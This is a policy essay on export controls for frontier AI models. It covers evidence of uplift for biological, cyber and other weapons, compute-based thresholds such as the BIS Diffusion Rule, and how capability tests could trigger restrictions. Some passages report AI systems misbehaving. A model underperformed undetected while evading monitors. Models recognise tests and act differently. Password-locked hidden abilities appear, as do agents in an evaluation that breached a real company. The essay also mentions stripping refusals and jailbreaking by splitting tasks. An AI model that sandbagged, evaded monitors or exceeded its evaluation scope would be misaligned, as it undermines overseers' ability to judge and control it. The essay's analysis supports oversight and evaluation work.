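Someone who wants to make a biological weapon has to plan the work, obtain materials, carry out the laboratory steps, produce enough of the agent and deliver it. A model can ease the planning, find published methods, suggest designs and help when something fails, but it cannot supply the materials or the laboratory. Much of the laboratory work also depends on skills learned through practice, such as keeping samples sterile or judging by eye whether cells are healthy.

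The best public evidence on how far a model can make up for a lack of laboratory experience is a randomised trial, *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026). The researchers recruited 153 people around Boston, mostly undergraduates, with no more than two weeks of relevant laboratory experience. They randomly assigned 76 to use the internet alone and 77 to use the internet plus the leading models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, with safety classifiers switched off. Everyone received four hours of training in using such models before being assigned to a group.

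The participants then worked alone in a fully equipped laboratory for up to 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks in the summer of 2025. They attempted five tasks that together resemble building a virus from its genetic sequence, using a harmless virus common in gene therapy. The researchers gave them goals but no instructions, and the staff who judged the results did not know which group each sample came from.

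The main measure was whether a participant completed all three core tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus. Four of the 77 people with models did so (5.2 per cent), compared with five of the 76 without (6.6 per cent). The uplift on this measure was slightly negative, though the difference could easily be due to chance.

The models seemed to help with parts of the work. In the cell culture task, 68.8 per cent of the model group succeeded, against 55.3 per cent of the internet group. This difference fell just short of statistical significance, but it was significant when Hong and colleagues counted only participants who attended at least 35 sessions. People with models also got further through the intermediate steps of most tasks. Models were less useful for assembling DNA, where they often gave wrong sequences or recommended the wrong supplies. Both groups rated YouTube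 more helpful than any single model.

So few people finished that the trial could not rule out a substantial effect. The 95 per cent confidence interval for the ratio of success rates runs from 0.24 to 2.62, so the models could have cut the chance of success by three-quarters or more than doubled it. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of 18.8 per cent without models and 40.4 per cent with them. They later pooled all five tasks and estimated that models made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely (range 0.74 to 2.62). This is their most informative figure, but they chose the analysis after seeing how few people had finished.

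The trial was easier than a real attack in some ways, because participants did not have to buy materials, set up a laboratory, or join the tasks into one project. It was harder in others, because they worked alone, had a fixed number of weeks, and could not study at home. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, helped fund the trial. The funders were consulted on the design but had no authority over it.

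The result is also weak evidence about the models of 2026, because participants used earlier ones such as Claude Opus 4, Gemini 2.5 and, for the last two weeks, GPT-5. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their findings as an estimate of the worst case. Mistakes with DNA sequences were one of the main obstacles. A better model might make fewer of them, but it would still have to get a beginner to handle cells correctly.

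Companies have added protections before having firm evidence of uplift. OpenAI treated its ChatGPT agent as High capability in biology and chemistry, although it had no definitive evidence that the model could help a novice cause severe biological harm. In 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under what it calls ASL-3 protections, including classifiers and tighter security, while unsure whether the model had reached the relevant threshold. The results of the trial, which used the same model, suggest that Anthropic acted early, which was reasonable when the alternative was to wait months for a trial.

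Anthropic judged that a later model, Claude Mythos Preview, had probably crossed CB-1, according to *CB Threat Models*, a summary of the company's assessments. The AI news site gentic.news reports that Anthropic placed Fable 5 and Mythos 5 above CB-1 but below CB-2, and added protections against both kinds of weapon.

Anthropic (2026) revised the CB-2 threshold on 26 May, two weeks before those models came out. According to ConductAtlas' *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification*, the earlier version covered models that could help expert-backed teams with moderate resources, whereas the new one requires a model to stand in for a world-leading specialist. Anthropic called this a clarification. On a plain reading, the new test is harder to meet, because a model could help a team of experts a great deal without replacing the specialist they lack. The timing does not prove that Anthropic had Mythos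 5 in mind, but a government that tied a legal restriction to a company's own threshold would have to account for changes like this.

A finding that a model has not crossed a threshold also calls for caution, because low test scores are weaker evidence of safety than high scores are of danger. No one can ethically test whether a model helps a team build a novel pathogen, so developers rely on partial tests, and gentic.news argues that the gaps bias results towards "not crossed". It suggests intermediate warning levels as a remedy. A model might also underperform in a test. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that when testers pushed Astra to evade the company's monitors, it could underperform undetected.

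### Chemical weapons

The chemistry of the best-known chemical agents is decades old, so a model helps a user more by planning the work and correcting mistakes than by explaining the chemistry. The main obstacles are physical. Many precursor chemicals are under international control, and the work can kill the person doing it. Because a chemical agent does not reproduce, an attacker who wants to harm thousands of people has to make and spread a large quantity.

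The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo, which released sarin on the Tokyo subway in 1995, had trained chemists and its own production plant but killed far fewer people than it intended. A novice with a model and no plant would face most of the same obstacles with less skill. Advice on why production was failing could be much more valuable to a group that already had a plant and materials than to a novice.

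Company thresholds are a weak guide here because they combine chemical and biological weapons. OpenAI prioritizes biological tests because the possible harm is greater, and uses the results as indicators for the whole category. A model that is good at troubleshooting cell cultures may be no better than a textbook at industrial chemistry, so a High rating does not mean the model is dangerous in both fields.

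### Nuclear weapons

Information is least useful to a novice or a terrorist group when the weapon is nuclear. A bomb needs enriched uranium or plutonium, and a model's answers can't replace the large industrial facilities needed to produce either, which are expensive and difficult to hide. But a state that has or is building such facilities might use a model to run simulations, solve manufacturing problems or organise purchases, which could shorten its weapons programme even if the programme would have succeeded anyway.

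OpenAI treats nuclear and radiological weapons as a research category, with no High or Critical level. It would be concerned about a model that significantly accelerated undetected development of, or access to, a nuclear threat, or that helped with a radiological threat, which involves spreading radioactive material and needs no nuclear explosion. Anthropic's current weapons thresholds cover only chemical and biological weapons, though an earlier threshold, added in March 2025, also covered helping moderately resourced state programmes with nuclear and radiological weapons.

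Outside testers in this field struggle to check whether a model's answer is correct, because much of the knowledge they would need is classified. OpenAI says it would consult the US government about safeguards for this reason. Officials can learn less from a company's own evaluation here than they can for the other three kinds of weapon.

### Cyber weapons

A cyber weapon consists almost entirely of information. An attacker needs no controlled materials and can practise on copies of the target's software. A model can find flaws, write code to exploit them and plan the later stages of an attack. It cannot as easily supply access to a particular network, knowledge of that network's layout, or time to work before defenders notice. An attacker who wants to damage a power station also has to understand its machinery, which the public internet may not describe.

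Testers can measure a model's hacking ability much more directly than a biological capability, by asking the model to break into a test system and seeing whether it succeeds.

On 7 August 2026, OpenAI said in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it could not rule out that its Astra model was Critical. On 1 September, it concluded that Astra had reached that level. It had rated no earlier model, including GPT-5.6 Sol, above High.

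Astra scored 100 per cent on ExploitBench, a benchmark that tests whether a model can write exploits for known flaws. Its training data might have included some of the answers, so OpenAI built a second test from 20 serious, recently disclosed flaws in V8, the software that runs JavaScript in Google's Chrome browser. On this test, Astra ran its own code far more often than GPT-5.6 Sol and used two previously unknown flaws. Experts then tested it against a hardened browser and a hardened operating system. In each case it found several flaws and combined them into a working attack.

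These are OpenAI's own results, but the company had a commercial reason to reach a milder conclusion, because its concerns led it to delay parts of Astra's development and release. The results describe Astra with the access that OpenAI gives to vetted defenders, not the version sold to the public. A browser and an operating system are a small sample of the "many" critical systems in the definition. The tests are therefore strong evidence that Astra can find and exploit unknown flaws, but somewhat weaker evidence that it can do so across power grids, hospitals and banks.

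A real intrusion also requires an attacker to link many actions. In April and May 2026 the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, tested this ability with a simulated network attack of 32 steps. Small gains in reliability at each step greatly raise the chance of completing the whole attack. If a model had one try at each step and succeeded 90 per cent of the time, it would complete all 32 about 3 per cent of the time. That figure would rise to 19 per cent if it succeeded at each step 95 per cent of the time, and to 72 per cent at 99 per cent. A model would do better if it could retry failed steps, and probably worse against a live security team, which can shut it out after one mistake.

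In the summer of 2026, OpenAI also had an accidental test on a real target when agents running one of its cyber evaluations broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Astra, the first model that OpenAI rated Critical, was not involved, so models with lower ratings could already compromise a real company. A government that acted only on a Critical rating would have missed those models.

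### Experts, defenders and design tools

Most thresholds for known biological and chemical weapons concern novices, but some models may mainly help experts. *CB Threat Models* reports that Mythos Preview could save even experts substantial time. In an invented example, 200 novices attempt an attack over a decade, and a model raises each one's chance of success from 0.1 to 0.3 per cent, which adds 0.4 expected successful attacks. If the same model raises the chance for five expert teams from 20 to 30 per cent, it adds 0.5. Helping the experts adds slightly more danger, even though their chance of success rises by only half while the novices' triples.

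An expert team that uses a model to speed up production of a known weapon falls between the thresholds in the table. CB-1 and High are about people with basic training, while CB-2 and Critical mostly require a novel weapon. This gap matters for export controls because foreign state programmes employ experts. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* covers expert teams better for cyberattacks, where it counts both lower barriers for new attackers and greater impact from operations in general. For the other weapons, officials could ask whether the model solves a problem that the team could not solve or hire someone to solve. Saving time should count when delay has held the programme back.

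A model that finds software flaws can help both attackers and defenders. This ability still counts as a weapons capability, because its defensive uses do not reduce the help it gives attackers. Those uses do, however, affect how a government should respond. OpenAI initially limited Astra's most advanced cyber abilities to a small group of testers and planned to widen access for defenders later through a programme called Daybreak Blue.

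Specifying the task helps to keep ordinary debugging tools outside this definition. Finding an error in one's own code is routine, whereas OpenAI's Critical threshold describes writing a reliable exploit for an unknown flaw in a hardened system. Defenders sometimes need a working exploit to show that a flaw is serious, so a test of the task alone cannot distinguish them from attackers. The uplift also shrinks as users install patches, so the same model may give an attacker much less help with a flaw in September than it did in June.

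Biological design tools are hard to classify because they may be highly capable at one step of weapons development and useless at the rest. Researchers train these models on data such as protein or genetic sequences and use them to propose new sequences. A novice would not know how to use a list of these sequences, but the list could be enough for a skilled team that lacked only a design.

A tool of this kind would not meet CB-2 on its own, because Anthropic's definition covers the whole process, including dissemination. It could meet OpenAI's Critical threshold if it enabled an expert to develop a highly dangerous novel threat. OpenAI's approach is better here, since a team can handle the other steps with its own staff or a general model. Hong and colleagues note that newer systems specialised in biology make far fewer errors in sequence analysis, where the models in their trial struggled.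 Testers should therefore assess a design tool together with the general models a user could combine with it. Such a tool can be much smaller than a frontier model, so the computing power used to train it may not indicate what it can do.

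## Training compute as a trigger for controls on model weights

BIS nonetheless chose training compute as the trigger in January 2025, when it first tried to control models themselves. The Diffusion Rule required a licence to send a model's unpublished weights abroad if the developer had used at least 10^26 operations to train it, whether or not the model could help anyone build a weapon.

### Why BIS counted operations

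The rule was still meant to address weapons. BIS cited American intelligence and homeland security assessments that AI could help non-experts develop weapons of mass destruction and could support powerful cyberattacks. Developers had increased the computing power used to train their largest models by many orders of magnitude in a decade, and BIS attributed part of the models' progress to this increase. It expected the largest and most advanced models of the day to pose the greatest risks. Holding back their weights would give officials and developers time to understand each new generation and build protections before it spread.

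Before training starts, a developer knows roughly how much computation it will take. The rule of thumb is six operations per active weight per token, so a model with 300 billion active weights trained on 60 trillion tokens needs about 1.1 × 10^26 operations. Officials can check that figure against the number of chips and the length of the training run. Capabilities cannot be evaluated until the model is finished, and the parties may then dispute the results, as Anthropic and the government did over Fable 5. A model might also underperform in a test, but this would not change its training compute.

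The threshold also exempts most developers. At 40 per cent utilisation, 10^26 operations take about 70 million hours on an H100. At $2 an hour, that costs about $140 million, which few companies and no ordinary university laboratory could pay.

Reinforcement learning makes the count harder to agree on. Suppose a company spends 7 × 10^25 operations on initial training and 5 × 10^25 on reinforcement learning, of which 4 × 10^25 go into generating the model's attempts at problems. The total is 1.2 × 10^26 if generating the attempts is included and 8 × 10^25 if it is not. A rule has to specify whether to include it, or companies near the threshold will decide for themselves.

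### What classification 4E091 covered

The new control list entry, 4E091, applied only to model weights. According to Mondaq, it did not necessarily cover a model's architecture or supporting code, and fine-tuning counted towards the threshold of 10^26 operations. BIS believed that no existing model had reached the threshold but expected the most advanced ones to do so soon.

The licence requirement was worldwide, with an exception for companies headquartered in the United States or 18 allied countries. These companies could receive weights in any of those countries without a licence. They could also hold them elsewhere, outside the D:5 countries and Macau, in a facility that met BIS's security standards. BIS would presume denial for companies headquartered anywhere else. Poland was not one of the 18 countries, so a Polish company with servers in Munich would probably have been refused weights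 that a German company could have received in the same building.

The security standards in the operative text, reproduced in AGORA's *AI Diffusion Rule (US BIS)* (2025), included yearly outside audits, staff vetting and separate storage devices for the weights. The operator also had to limit how fast data could leave through each connection to the weights. If a connection was fast enough to transfer the whole weights file out within six months, the operator had to restrict it to a narrow, carefully reviewed API. For a two-terabyte file, the threshold is only about 127 kilobytes a second.

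Permanent employees of American and allied companies could work with the weights regardless of nationality. Anthropic's foreign engineers had no such exemption in June 2026. BIS also imposed no new restrictions on hosted access. It wanted foreign customers to keep using even the most advanced models through websites and APIs while it controlled where the weights were stored.

The rule applied to models trained abroad on controlled American chips, even if no American had worked on them. Simpson Thacher & Bartlett's *BIS Announces Worldwide Export Controls On Advanced Chips And AI Models* (2025) points out that a Chinese company would have needed a licence to give its own model to another company inside China. BIS would probably have had trouble learning of such a transfer.

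The same Chinese company could have avoided the requirement by publishing the weights, because 4E091 excluded published models. A closed model built from published weights was also exempt if the extra training stayed within 10^25 operations or 10 per cent of the training total, whichever was higher.

BIS also saw little point in controlling a closed model that was weaker than one anybody could download. It therefore excluded models trained with fewer operations than a developer would need to match the most advanced published model on "an aggregate of widely used benchmarks". If N is that number, the effective threshold was:

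T = max(10^26, N)

If matching a published model had taken 3 × 10^26 operations, every closed model trained with fewer would have been exempt from the controls. Companies could ask BIS to confirm that their model was exempt.

N depends on whose training methods one assumes. Meta reported using 3.8 × 10^25 operations to train the largest version of Llama 3.1, which it published in July 2024. DeepSeek-V3 came out five months later and matched or beat it on most of the benchmarks that DeepSeek reported. By the rule of thumb, DeepSeek-V3 took about 3.3 × 10^24 operations, less than a tenth as many as Llama. If the best published model comes from a developer this efficient, N may be very low. A less efficient company that used 1.5 × 10^26 operations to train a weaker closed model would then still need a licence, which BIS was trying to avoid.

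### Rescission without enforcement

Companies had until 15 May 2025 to comply. Chip makers and a technology trade association immediately attacked the rule, but mostly over its limits on chips, according to FedScoop's *Biden administration unveils export controls on AI models, chips*. Two days before the deadline, the new administration announced that it would rescind the rule, saying it would have stifled American innovation and damaged diplomatic relations, according to Mondaq's *Trump Administration Charts New Path On AI Export Controls* (2025). The article also notes that some AI companies had supported the rule. Akin Gump's *BIS Rescinds AI Diffusion Rule and Issues New Guidance* (2025) reports that Kessler told BIS's enforcement staff not to apply it.

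The text stayed in the regulations for another year and a half. Miller & Chevalier (2026) found it still there in mid-2026, so a control on weights formally existed when Lutnick wrote to Anthropic. It would not have helped him, because it did not cover hosted access. Holland & Knight confirms that the remote-access rule of November 2026 removed the text, which was still unenforced.

BIS therefore never had to classify a model under 4E091 over a developer's objections, or trace a transfer of weights abroad. The evidence on compute thresholds comes from how models have developed since, and from older controls that also used numerical thresholds.

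### What 10^26 operations buy after two years

Developers keep finding ways to get the same performance from less computation, through better architectures, cleaner data and improved training methods. Suppose a model needs 10^26 operations today to reach some dangerous capability, and the requirement falls threefold a year. After two years a developer needs:

10^26 ÷ 3² ≈ 1.1 × 10^25 operations

The second model can do the same harm as the first, but a rule set at 10^26 no longer covers it.

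Threefold a year is close to the middle of the published estimates. In 2020 Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown, then at OpenAI, found that the computation needed to match a well-known image classifier from 2012 had halved every 16 months, or about 1.7-fold a year. In 2024 Anson Ho and colleagues estimated a halving time of about eight months for language models from 2012 to 2023, or 2.8-fold a year, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of roughly 1.8 to 5.3. In January 2025 Dario Amodei guessed about fourfold a year. The table shows how many operations would match today's 10^26 at different rates.

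| Fall in required compute per year | After one year | After two years | After three years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.8-fold | 5.6 × 10^25 | 3.1 × 10^25 | 1.7 × 10^25 |
| 3-fold | 3.3 × 10^25 | 1.1 × 10^25 | 3.7 × 10^24 |
| 4-fold | 2.5 × 10^25 | 6.3 × 10^24 | 1.6 × 10^24 |
| 5.3-fold | 1.9 × 10^25 | 3.6 × 10^24 | 6.7 × 10^23 |

In about three and a half years at the threefold rate, the 2.3 × 10^24 operations that a Chinese company can get in 90 days at the November 2026 threshold would be enough to train a model that takes 10^26 operations now.

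These estimates are based on how well models classify images or predict text, and the computing power needed for skill at finding software flaws may fall at a different rate. Developers with little computing power may also take longer to catch up than the table implies. Hans Gundlach and colleagues at MIT reported in 2025 that most of the improvement they could explain since 2012 came from methods whose advantage grows with scale, and that progress for small models had been far slower. Still, all the estimates show that the computing power needed for a given level of performance is falling, so a fixed threshold lets more capable models through every year.

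According to Simpson Thacher & Bartlett, the rule suggested that BIS might raise the threshold over time, with advice from the Department of Energy and the AI Safety Institute (now CAISI). The exclusion for models weaker than the best published one could also only raise it. Raising it made sense because the largest models keep growing, and a fixed threshold would soon cover every serious developer's main product. But the same threshold could not also control a particular dangerous capability, because BIS would have to lower it as models needed less compute to reach that capability.

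### Distillation, computation during use and specialised models

Distillation lets a developer benefit from computation that someone else paid for. In January 2025 DeepSeek used about 800,000 examples, mostly generated with its R1 model, to train smaller open models, including one with 32 billion weights. If those examples came to ten billion tokens, a single pass through them would have taken that model about 2 × 10^21 operations. Including the model's original training, the total was well under a tenth of 10^26 operations. DeepSeek reported that the model beat OpenAI's o1-mini on several mathematics and programming benchmarks.

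A rule could also count the teacher model's training compute, but officials would have to know which model produced the examples. A distilled model tends to match its teacher best on the kinds of problems it was trained on and may be much weaker on others. That weakness would do little to reduce the risk of hacking if the examples were all about breaking into computers. Because the Diffusion Rule did not restrict hosted access, a company abroad could have queried a controlled model without receiving its weights.

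Computation at the time of use also adds capability, which a measure of training compute does not include. A model can reason at greater length before it answers, or try a problem many times. If it writes a working exploit in 2 per cent of independent attempts, a hundred attempts give an 87 per cent chance of at least one success. Repeated attempts help much more with exploits, which an attacker can test automatically, than with biological weapons, where checking one answer may take weeks in a laboratory. Limits on chips help here, unlike limits on training, because an attacker needs chips to run the attempts.

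Small specialised models are the most awkward case for the threshold, because BIS justified the rule with the example of a model trained on data about chemical compounds or biological sequences, which could help non-experts design and produce weapons. The Arc Institute, a Californian non-profit, released a DNA model of this kind, Evo 2, in 2025. It has 40 billion weights and was trained on about 9.3 trillion units of genetic sequence. That comes to roughly 2.2 × 10^24 operations, about 2 per cent of the threshold. Its developers left out viruses that infect humans and other complex organisms, partly to reduce the risk of misuse. A developer with worse intentions could have included them with almost no extra computation.

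President Biden's October 2023 executive order on AI required developers to report models trained with more than 10^26 operations, or more than 10^23 if they were trained mainly on biological sequences. Evo 2 would have been far above the lower limit. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, a week after BIS issued its own rule with the single threshold. A lower limit for biology would have covered many harmless research models, but that is a smaller problem for a reporting requirement than for an export ban.

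A compute threshold is easiest to defend against these objections when it is used to decide which models must be examined. Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler argued in 2024 that training compute is a good initial filter for finding models that need closer scrutiny, but should not by itself determine what precautions a developer takes. The European Union's AI Act partly follows this approach. It presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 operations poses systemic risk, but the developer can contest the presumption, and the Commission can designate a model below the threshold. Sara Hooker, a machine-learning researcher, was more sceptical, arguing in a 2024 paper that the relationship between compute and risk is too uncertain and changes too fast for fixed thresholds to work well. This is a serious objection to barring exports based on compute. If the threshold only selects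 models for examination, the objection mostly means that officials should set it low, revise it often and have another way of finding specialised models.

### The computer limits of the 1990s

The United States had used computing power as a trigger before. In the 1990s it required licences to export fast computers, which can help design nuclear weapons and break codes. It measured their speed in millions of theoretical operations per second (MTOPS). From 1996, exporting a computer to a group of countries that included China and Russia required a licence above 2,000 MTOPS for military buyers and above 7,000 MTOPS for civilian buyers.

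Ordinary computers soon reached these limits. In 1999 Apple advertised its Power Mac G4 desktop as a personal computer that the government classed as a weapon. Officials raised the limits repeatedly, and by 2002 the limit for the same countries was 190,000 MTOPS, 95 times the original military limit. Congress had slowed the increases by requiring a 180-day wait before some changes took effect, and it later cut the wait to 60 days.

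Buyers could also connect several computers that needed no licence into a cluster that exceeded the licensing limit. The General Accounting Office, which audited the government for Congress, criticised the measure for this reason. It also complained that officials had raised the limits mainly in response to what was on the market, without properly assessing what the faster computers would let other countries do.

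BIS seems to have learned part of this lesson, since the November 2026 rule counts linked data centres together. The other part applies directly to the 10^26-operation threshold. Repeatedly raising a limit because the technology has become common may be sensible trade policy, but each increase should come with a finding about what buyers can now do. Models are harder to control in one respect, because 10^26 operations produce a more capable model each year, whereas a 2,000-MTOPS computer was no more useful for designing a warhead in 2002 than in 1996, apart from better software.

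### Three hundred kilometres and 500 kilograms

The Missile Technology Control Regime, which the United States and six allies set up in 1987, bases its thresholds on the weapon a missile would carry. Its members agree on a strong presumption against exporting any complete rocket or unmanned aircraft that can carry at least 500 kilograms for at least 300 kilometres. A simple first-generation nuclear warhead weighs about 500 kilograms, and 300 kilometres is far enough to matter in a regional war. These figures have lasted almost four decades because neither the weight of a crude warhead nor the distance between neighbouring capitals depends on progress in rocket engineering.

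The regime's members also consider what a missile could do if the buyer modified it. A rocket that carries 800 kilograms for 250 kilometres may travel more than 300 kilometres with a lighter load, so members account for the trade-off between range and payload. The equivalent for model weights would be to test the model without safeguards and with as much inference compute as a capable attacker could afford.

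Defining controls by the weapon's characteristics has not prevented all evasion. Russia offered an export version of its Iskander missile with a range of about 280 kilometres, and India and Russia stated a range of 290 kilometres for the BrahMos, which they built jointly. The definition also caught large surveillance drones, which can meet both of its thresholds although they are slow and buyers mostly want them for reconnaissance. In 2020 the United States announced that it would treat drones flying slower than 800 kilometres an hour more leniently.

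Engineers can calculate a missile's range from its design and confirm it in a flight test. There is no comparable way to measure how much a model helps with a pathogen, but a trial break-in comes close for cyberattacks. An export rule for models could therefore define weapons capability most precisely for cyberattacks, where the government has already used its powers.

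## How a capability evaluation could trigger a restriction

A trial break-in shows what one model did against one target. Before officials can bar an export based on such a result, they have to decide which models to test and when, who runs the tests, whether the safeguards are on, what the threshold is, and how sure they must be that a model has crossed it. They also have to decide what the consequence is, how the developer can challenge it, and when it ends. The June order to Anthropic imposed a consequence without a published threshold.

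### Which models to test, and when

Few people can test a model for weapons capability, so officials need a simple way to choose which models to test. Training compute is good enough for that, even if it has faults as a trigger for the restriction itself. In its *Advanced AI Framework*, a set of proposals for legislators, Anthropic (2026) suggests covering developers that use more than 10^25 operations to train a model and have either yearly AI revenue above $500 million or a yearly AI research and development budget above $1 billion. The revenue and budget tests spare small companies a lot of paperwork, which is reasonable in a general safety law. They would be a mistake in export control, because a small company's dangerous model is as useful to a foreign army as a large company's. Officials would also need another way to find small biological design tools, such as asking developers what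 data they trained on.

The test has to come after the training that shapes the model's abilities and before the developer copies the weights to a server abroad. In a commercial launch, these two steps may be only days apart. A developer that wanted to launch in Europe and America on the same day would have to finish the model earlier, or serve Europeans from servers in the United States until the results came in.

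Models also change after release. Anthropic's framework would require developers to publish a new system card, a report on a model's tests and risks, whenever they deploy a model that is materially more capable than their earlier ones or has materially weaker safeguards. An export rule could require a retest in the same two cases.

### Who runs the tests

Developers know their own models best and can test them earliest, but they lose money if a model fails an evaluation. Government testers can use classified information, which matters most for nuclear weapons, but they are few. Independent evaluators could fill the gap, though Anthropic accepts that the field is immature. It suggests that agencies rate evaluators and assign them to developers at random in high-stakes cases, so that companies cannot pick a lenient one. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier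 AI* (2026) finds a similar problem in OpenAI's blueprint for federal regulation, whose severe-risk evaluations and outside audits depend on methods that do not exist yet.

An export restriction has legal force, so an official has to make the final finding, even if someone else ran the tests. That official may disagree with the testers, as apparently happened over the safeguards on Fable 5. A rule could at least require the official's office to give the developer the testers' conclusions and explain any disagreement with them.

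### Safeguards off for weights, on for hosted access

A recipient of a model's weights can remove its refusals cheaply. In 2023, Simon Lermen and colleagues did this to the 70-billion-weight chat version of Meta's Llama 2 for less than $200. The provider's filters and account checks are not included with the weights. Testers judging a transfer of weights should therefore measure what a capable recipient could make the model do, by testing it without refusal training or filters and after some extra training on the harmful task.

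With hosted access, the provider controls the safeguards and can repair them. If officials evaluated hosted access with the safeguards off, they would deny foreign customers a model because of abilities those customers could not use. But a test with the safeguards on must include a serious attempt to get past them. Skilled testers need weeks to look for jailbreaks, using several accounts and splitting a harmful task into innocent-looking requests, as an intelligence service would.

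Testing without safeguards first makes sense, because a model that stays below the threshold needs no further testing for either weight exports or hosted access. Suppose the threshold is success in 10 per cent of runs of a simulated network attack. A model succeeds in 40 per cent of runs without safeguards, and in 1 per cent when skilled attackers have to get past them. The developer would need a licence to send the weights abroad but could sell hosted access anywhere. If someone then found a jailbreak that raised the second figure to 30 per cent, hosted access would also be over the threshold until the developer fixed the flaw. The jailbreak would not affect the decision on weights. Under a rule like this, the flaw that Amazon's researchers reported in June would have counted only against hosted access to Fable 5.

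When a developer runs a model on its own servers abroad, officials need results from tests both with and without safeguards. The foreign customer gets only hosted access, but the weights have left the country. Officials can use the test without safeguards to judge what a thief would gain, and the data centre's security to judge how likely a theft is. Under Anthropic's framework, an agency would judge the risk of models "as deployed", taking active safeguards into account. The framework deals with theft separately, through the developer's security programme. That suits a law on releasing models but leaves out most of what an official has to know before a transfer of weights.

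### How sure the testers must be

Even a numerical threshold leaves room for doubt, because testers see only a sample of what a model can do. If a model fails all 20 runs of the simulated attack, its true success rate could still be as high as 14 per cent (at 95 per cent confidence), which is above the threshold in the example. It would take 29 failures in a row to rule out a rate of 10 per cent, and about 300 to rule out 1 per cent. Testers can run an automated cyber test that many times, but they can't do anything similar in biology, where even an eight-week trial with novices was inconclusive.

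The burden of proof determines what happens when a test is inconclusive, as most tests for biological weapons capability will be. An inconclusive result leaves a model unrestricted if officials must prove that it exceeds the capability threshold, but the model is restricted if the developer must prove that it falls below.

Who should bear the burden of proof depends on whether the decision is reversible. Nobody can recall weights from a foreign government that has copied them, so before a transfer to an untrusted recipient, the developer should have to show that the model is below the threshold. A provider can close hosted access within hours, so officials should have to show that the model, with its safeguards, is above the threshold before they cut anyone off.

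### Twenty models, two of them over the line

Suppose officials test 20 models a year, two of which are over the threshold, and the test is right 90 per cent of the time for models on either side of it. On average, the test will flag 1.8 of the two models over the threshold and 1.8 of the 18 under it, so a flagged model is as likely to be under the threshold as over it. The test will also miss an average of one model over the threshold every five years.

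A second test helps if its errors are independent of the first one's. The table shows the effect of restricting a model only when both tests flag it, and of restricting it when either one does.

| Average per year | Flagged correctly | Flagged wrongly | Dangerous but missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| One test | 1.8 | 1.8 | 0.2 |
| Two tests, both must flag | 1.62 | 0.18 | 0.38 |
| Two tests, either is enough | 1.98 | 3.42 | 0.02 |

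Restricting a model only when both tests flag it prevents nine-tenths of the wrongful restrictions but nearly doubles the number of dangerous models that get through. Restricting a model when either test flags it catches almost all the dangerous ones but also restricts more than three harmless models a year. The second policy is easier to defend for model weights, and the first for hosted access.

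Independent evaluations are hard to achieve. Running the same benchmark twice repeats its mistakes, and two benchmarks that share an author or a method may also share mistakes. A test by an outside team that builds its own targets would be a much better check.

The proportions will also change as models improve. If ten of the 20 models were over the line, the same single test would flag nine correctly and one wrongly. False alarms would hardly matter any more, but the test would miss a dangerous model every year.

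### Four ways a test can mislead

The example treats errors as random, but in practice several of them consistently make a model look safer than it is.

Weak elicitation is probably the most common reason a test misses a dangerous model. Elicitation means getting a model to perform as well as it can, through better prompts, software tools, retries or a little training on the task. Tom Davidson and colleagues estimated in 2023 that most such improvements they surveyed raised benchmark scores more than a fivefold increase in training compute would have, typically for less than 1 per cent of the original training cost. Testers with a few weeks will miss tricks that thousands of users find in a year. If weak elicitation cut the share of dangerous models the test catches from 90 to 60 per cent, the test would flag, on average, only 1.2 of the two dangerous models and still flag 1.8 harmless ones.

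Models can also often tell a test from ordinary use. In 2025 Joe Needham and colleagues showed models transcripts of both kinds and asked which were which. The best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored 0.83, compared with 0.92 for people, on a scale where guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect record scores 1. A model that recognises a weapons test may refuse or perform badly because of how its developer trained it, and then behave differently with a real user. Training the model further on the task can partly fix this. In 2024 Ryan Greenblatt and colleagues trained models to hide an ability unless the prompt contained a password, and found that further training on a few good demonstrations often brought it back. Government testers can use this method only if the developer gives them the weights or runs the training for them, so ordinary API access is not enough.

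Once a benchmark is saturated, with every strong model scoring close to 100 per cent, it can no longer show which of them is more dangerous. A model can also look more dangerous than it is if the answers were in its training data, which may have contributed to Astra's perfect exploit score. A regulation that named a particular benchmark would be out of date within a year or two. It would be better to define the ability in the regulation and let the testers replace the questions.

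Fine-tuning a model after it has been tested can make a correct result outdated. A developer's model may pass in March, and the developer may then spend the summer training it to write better code, which also makes it better at exploiting code. The *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a U.S. House bill on frontier models, counts fine-tuning and reinforcement learning towards its threshold of 10^26 operations, but the threshold only determines whether the bill covers the model. A small amount of well-chosen training can change a model's abilities without adding much to the total, so the decision to retest should depend on the purpose of the new training as well as its length.

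### Consequence, appeal and expiry

If half of an evaluation's positive results are wrong, a single positive result justifies a short hold on transferring the model's weights while a second team repeats the test, but not cutting off a product indefinitely. If the second test confirms the first, officials could reasonably require a licence, which would let them refuse some recipients and approve others. They could also require the developer to repair its safeguards, which is usually enough when the finding concerns access to a hosted model.

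A developer needs a way to contest the finding, but current export law offers little recourse. The Export Control Reform Act exempts BIS from most of the general statute that companies use to challenge federal agencies. A company can still argue that BIS went beyond the Act, as Legion did, but it would struggle to get a judge to examine whether the test was sound. A technical appeal, heard by people who did not run the original test, would be faster than a lawsuit and better suited to the dispute.

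The restriction should also end on a fixed date unless officials test the model again. Lutnick's June letter had no such date. A restriction on hosted access can end earlier, once the repaired safeguards pass a retest. The weights will retain the ability, but defenders may have patched the flaws that the model could exploit, and rivals may have published an equally capable model.

### Which arrangements are voluntary and which are classified

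The government already tests unreleased models. Google, Microsoft and xAI agreed in the spring of 2026 to give CAISI versions of their models with limited or no guardrails, according to *U.S. to Evaluate Upcoming Models*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI. Anthropic and OpenAI had accepted similar terms in 2024. The TRAINS (Testing Risks of AI for National Security) task force assesses the models for risks in cybersecurity, biology and chemical weapons. Its members come from Commerce, Defense, Energy, Homeland Security, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the National Institutes of Health. So officials have access to the kind of model they would need to test before deciding whether to restrict its weights. The companies take part voluntarily, and the administration did not disclose the terms of the agreements or what it would do about a bad result.

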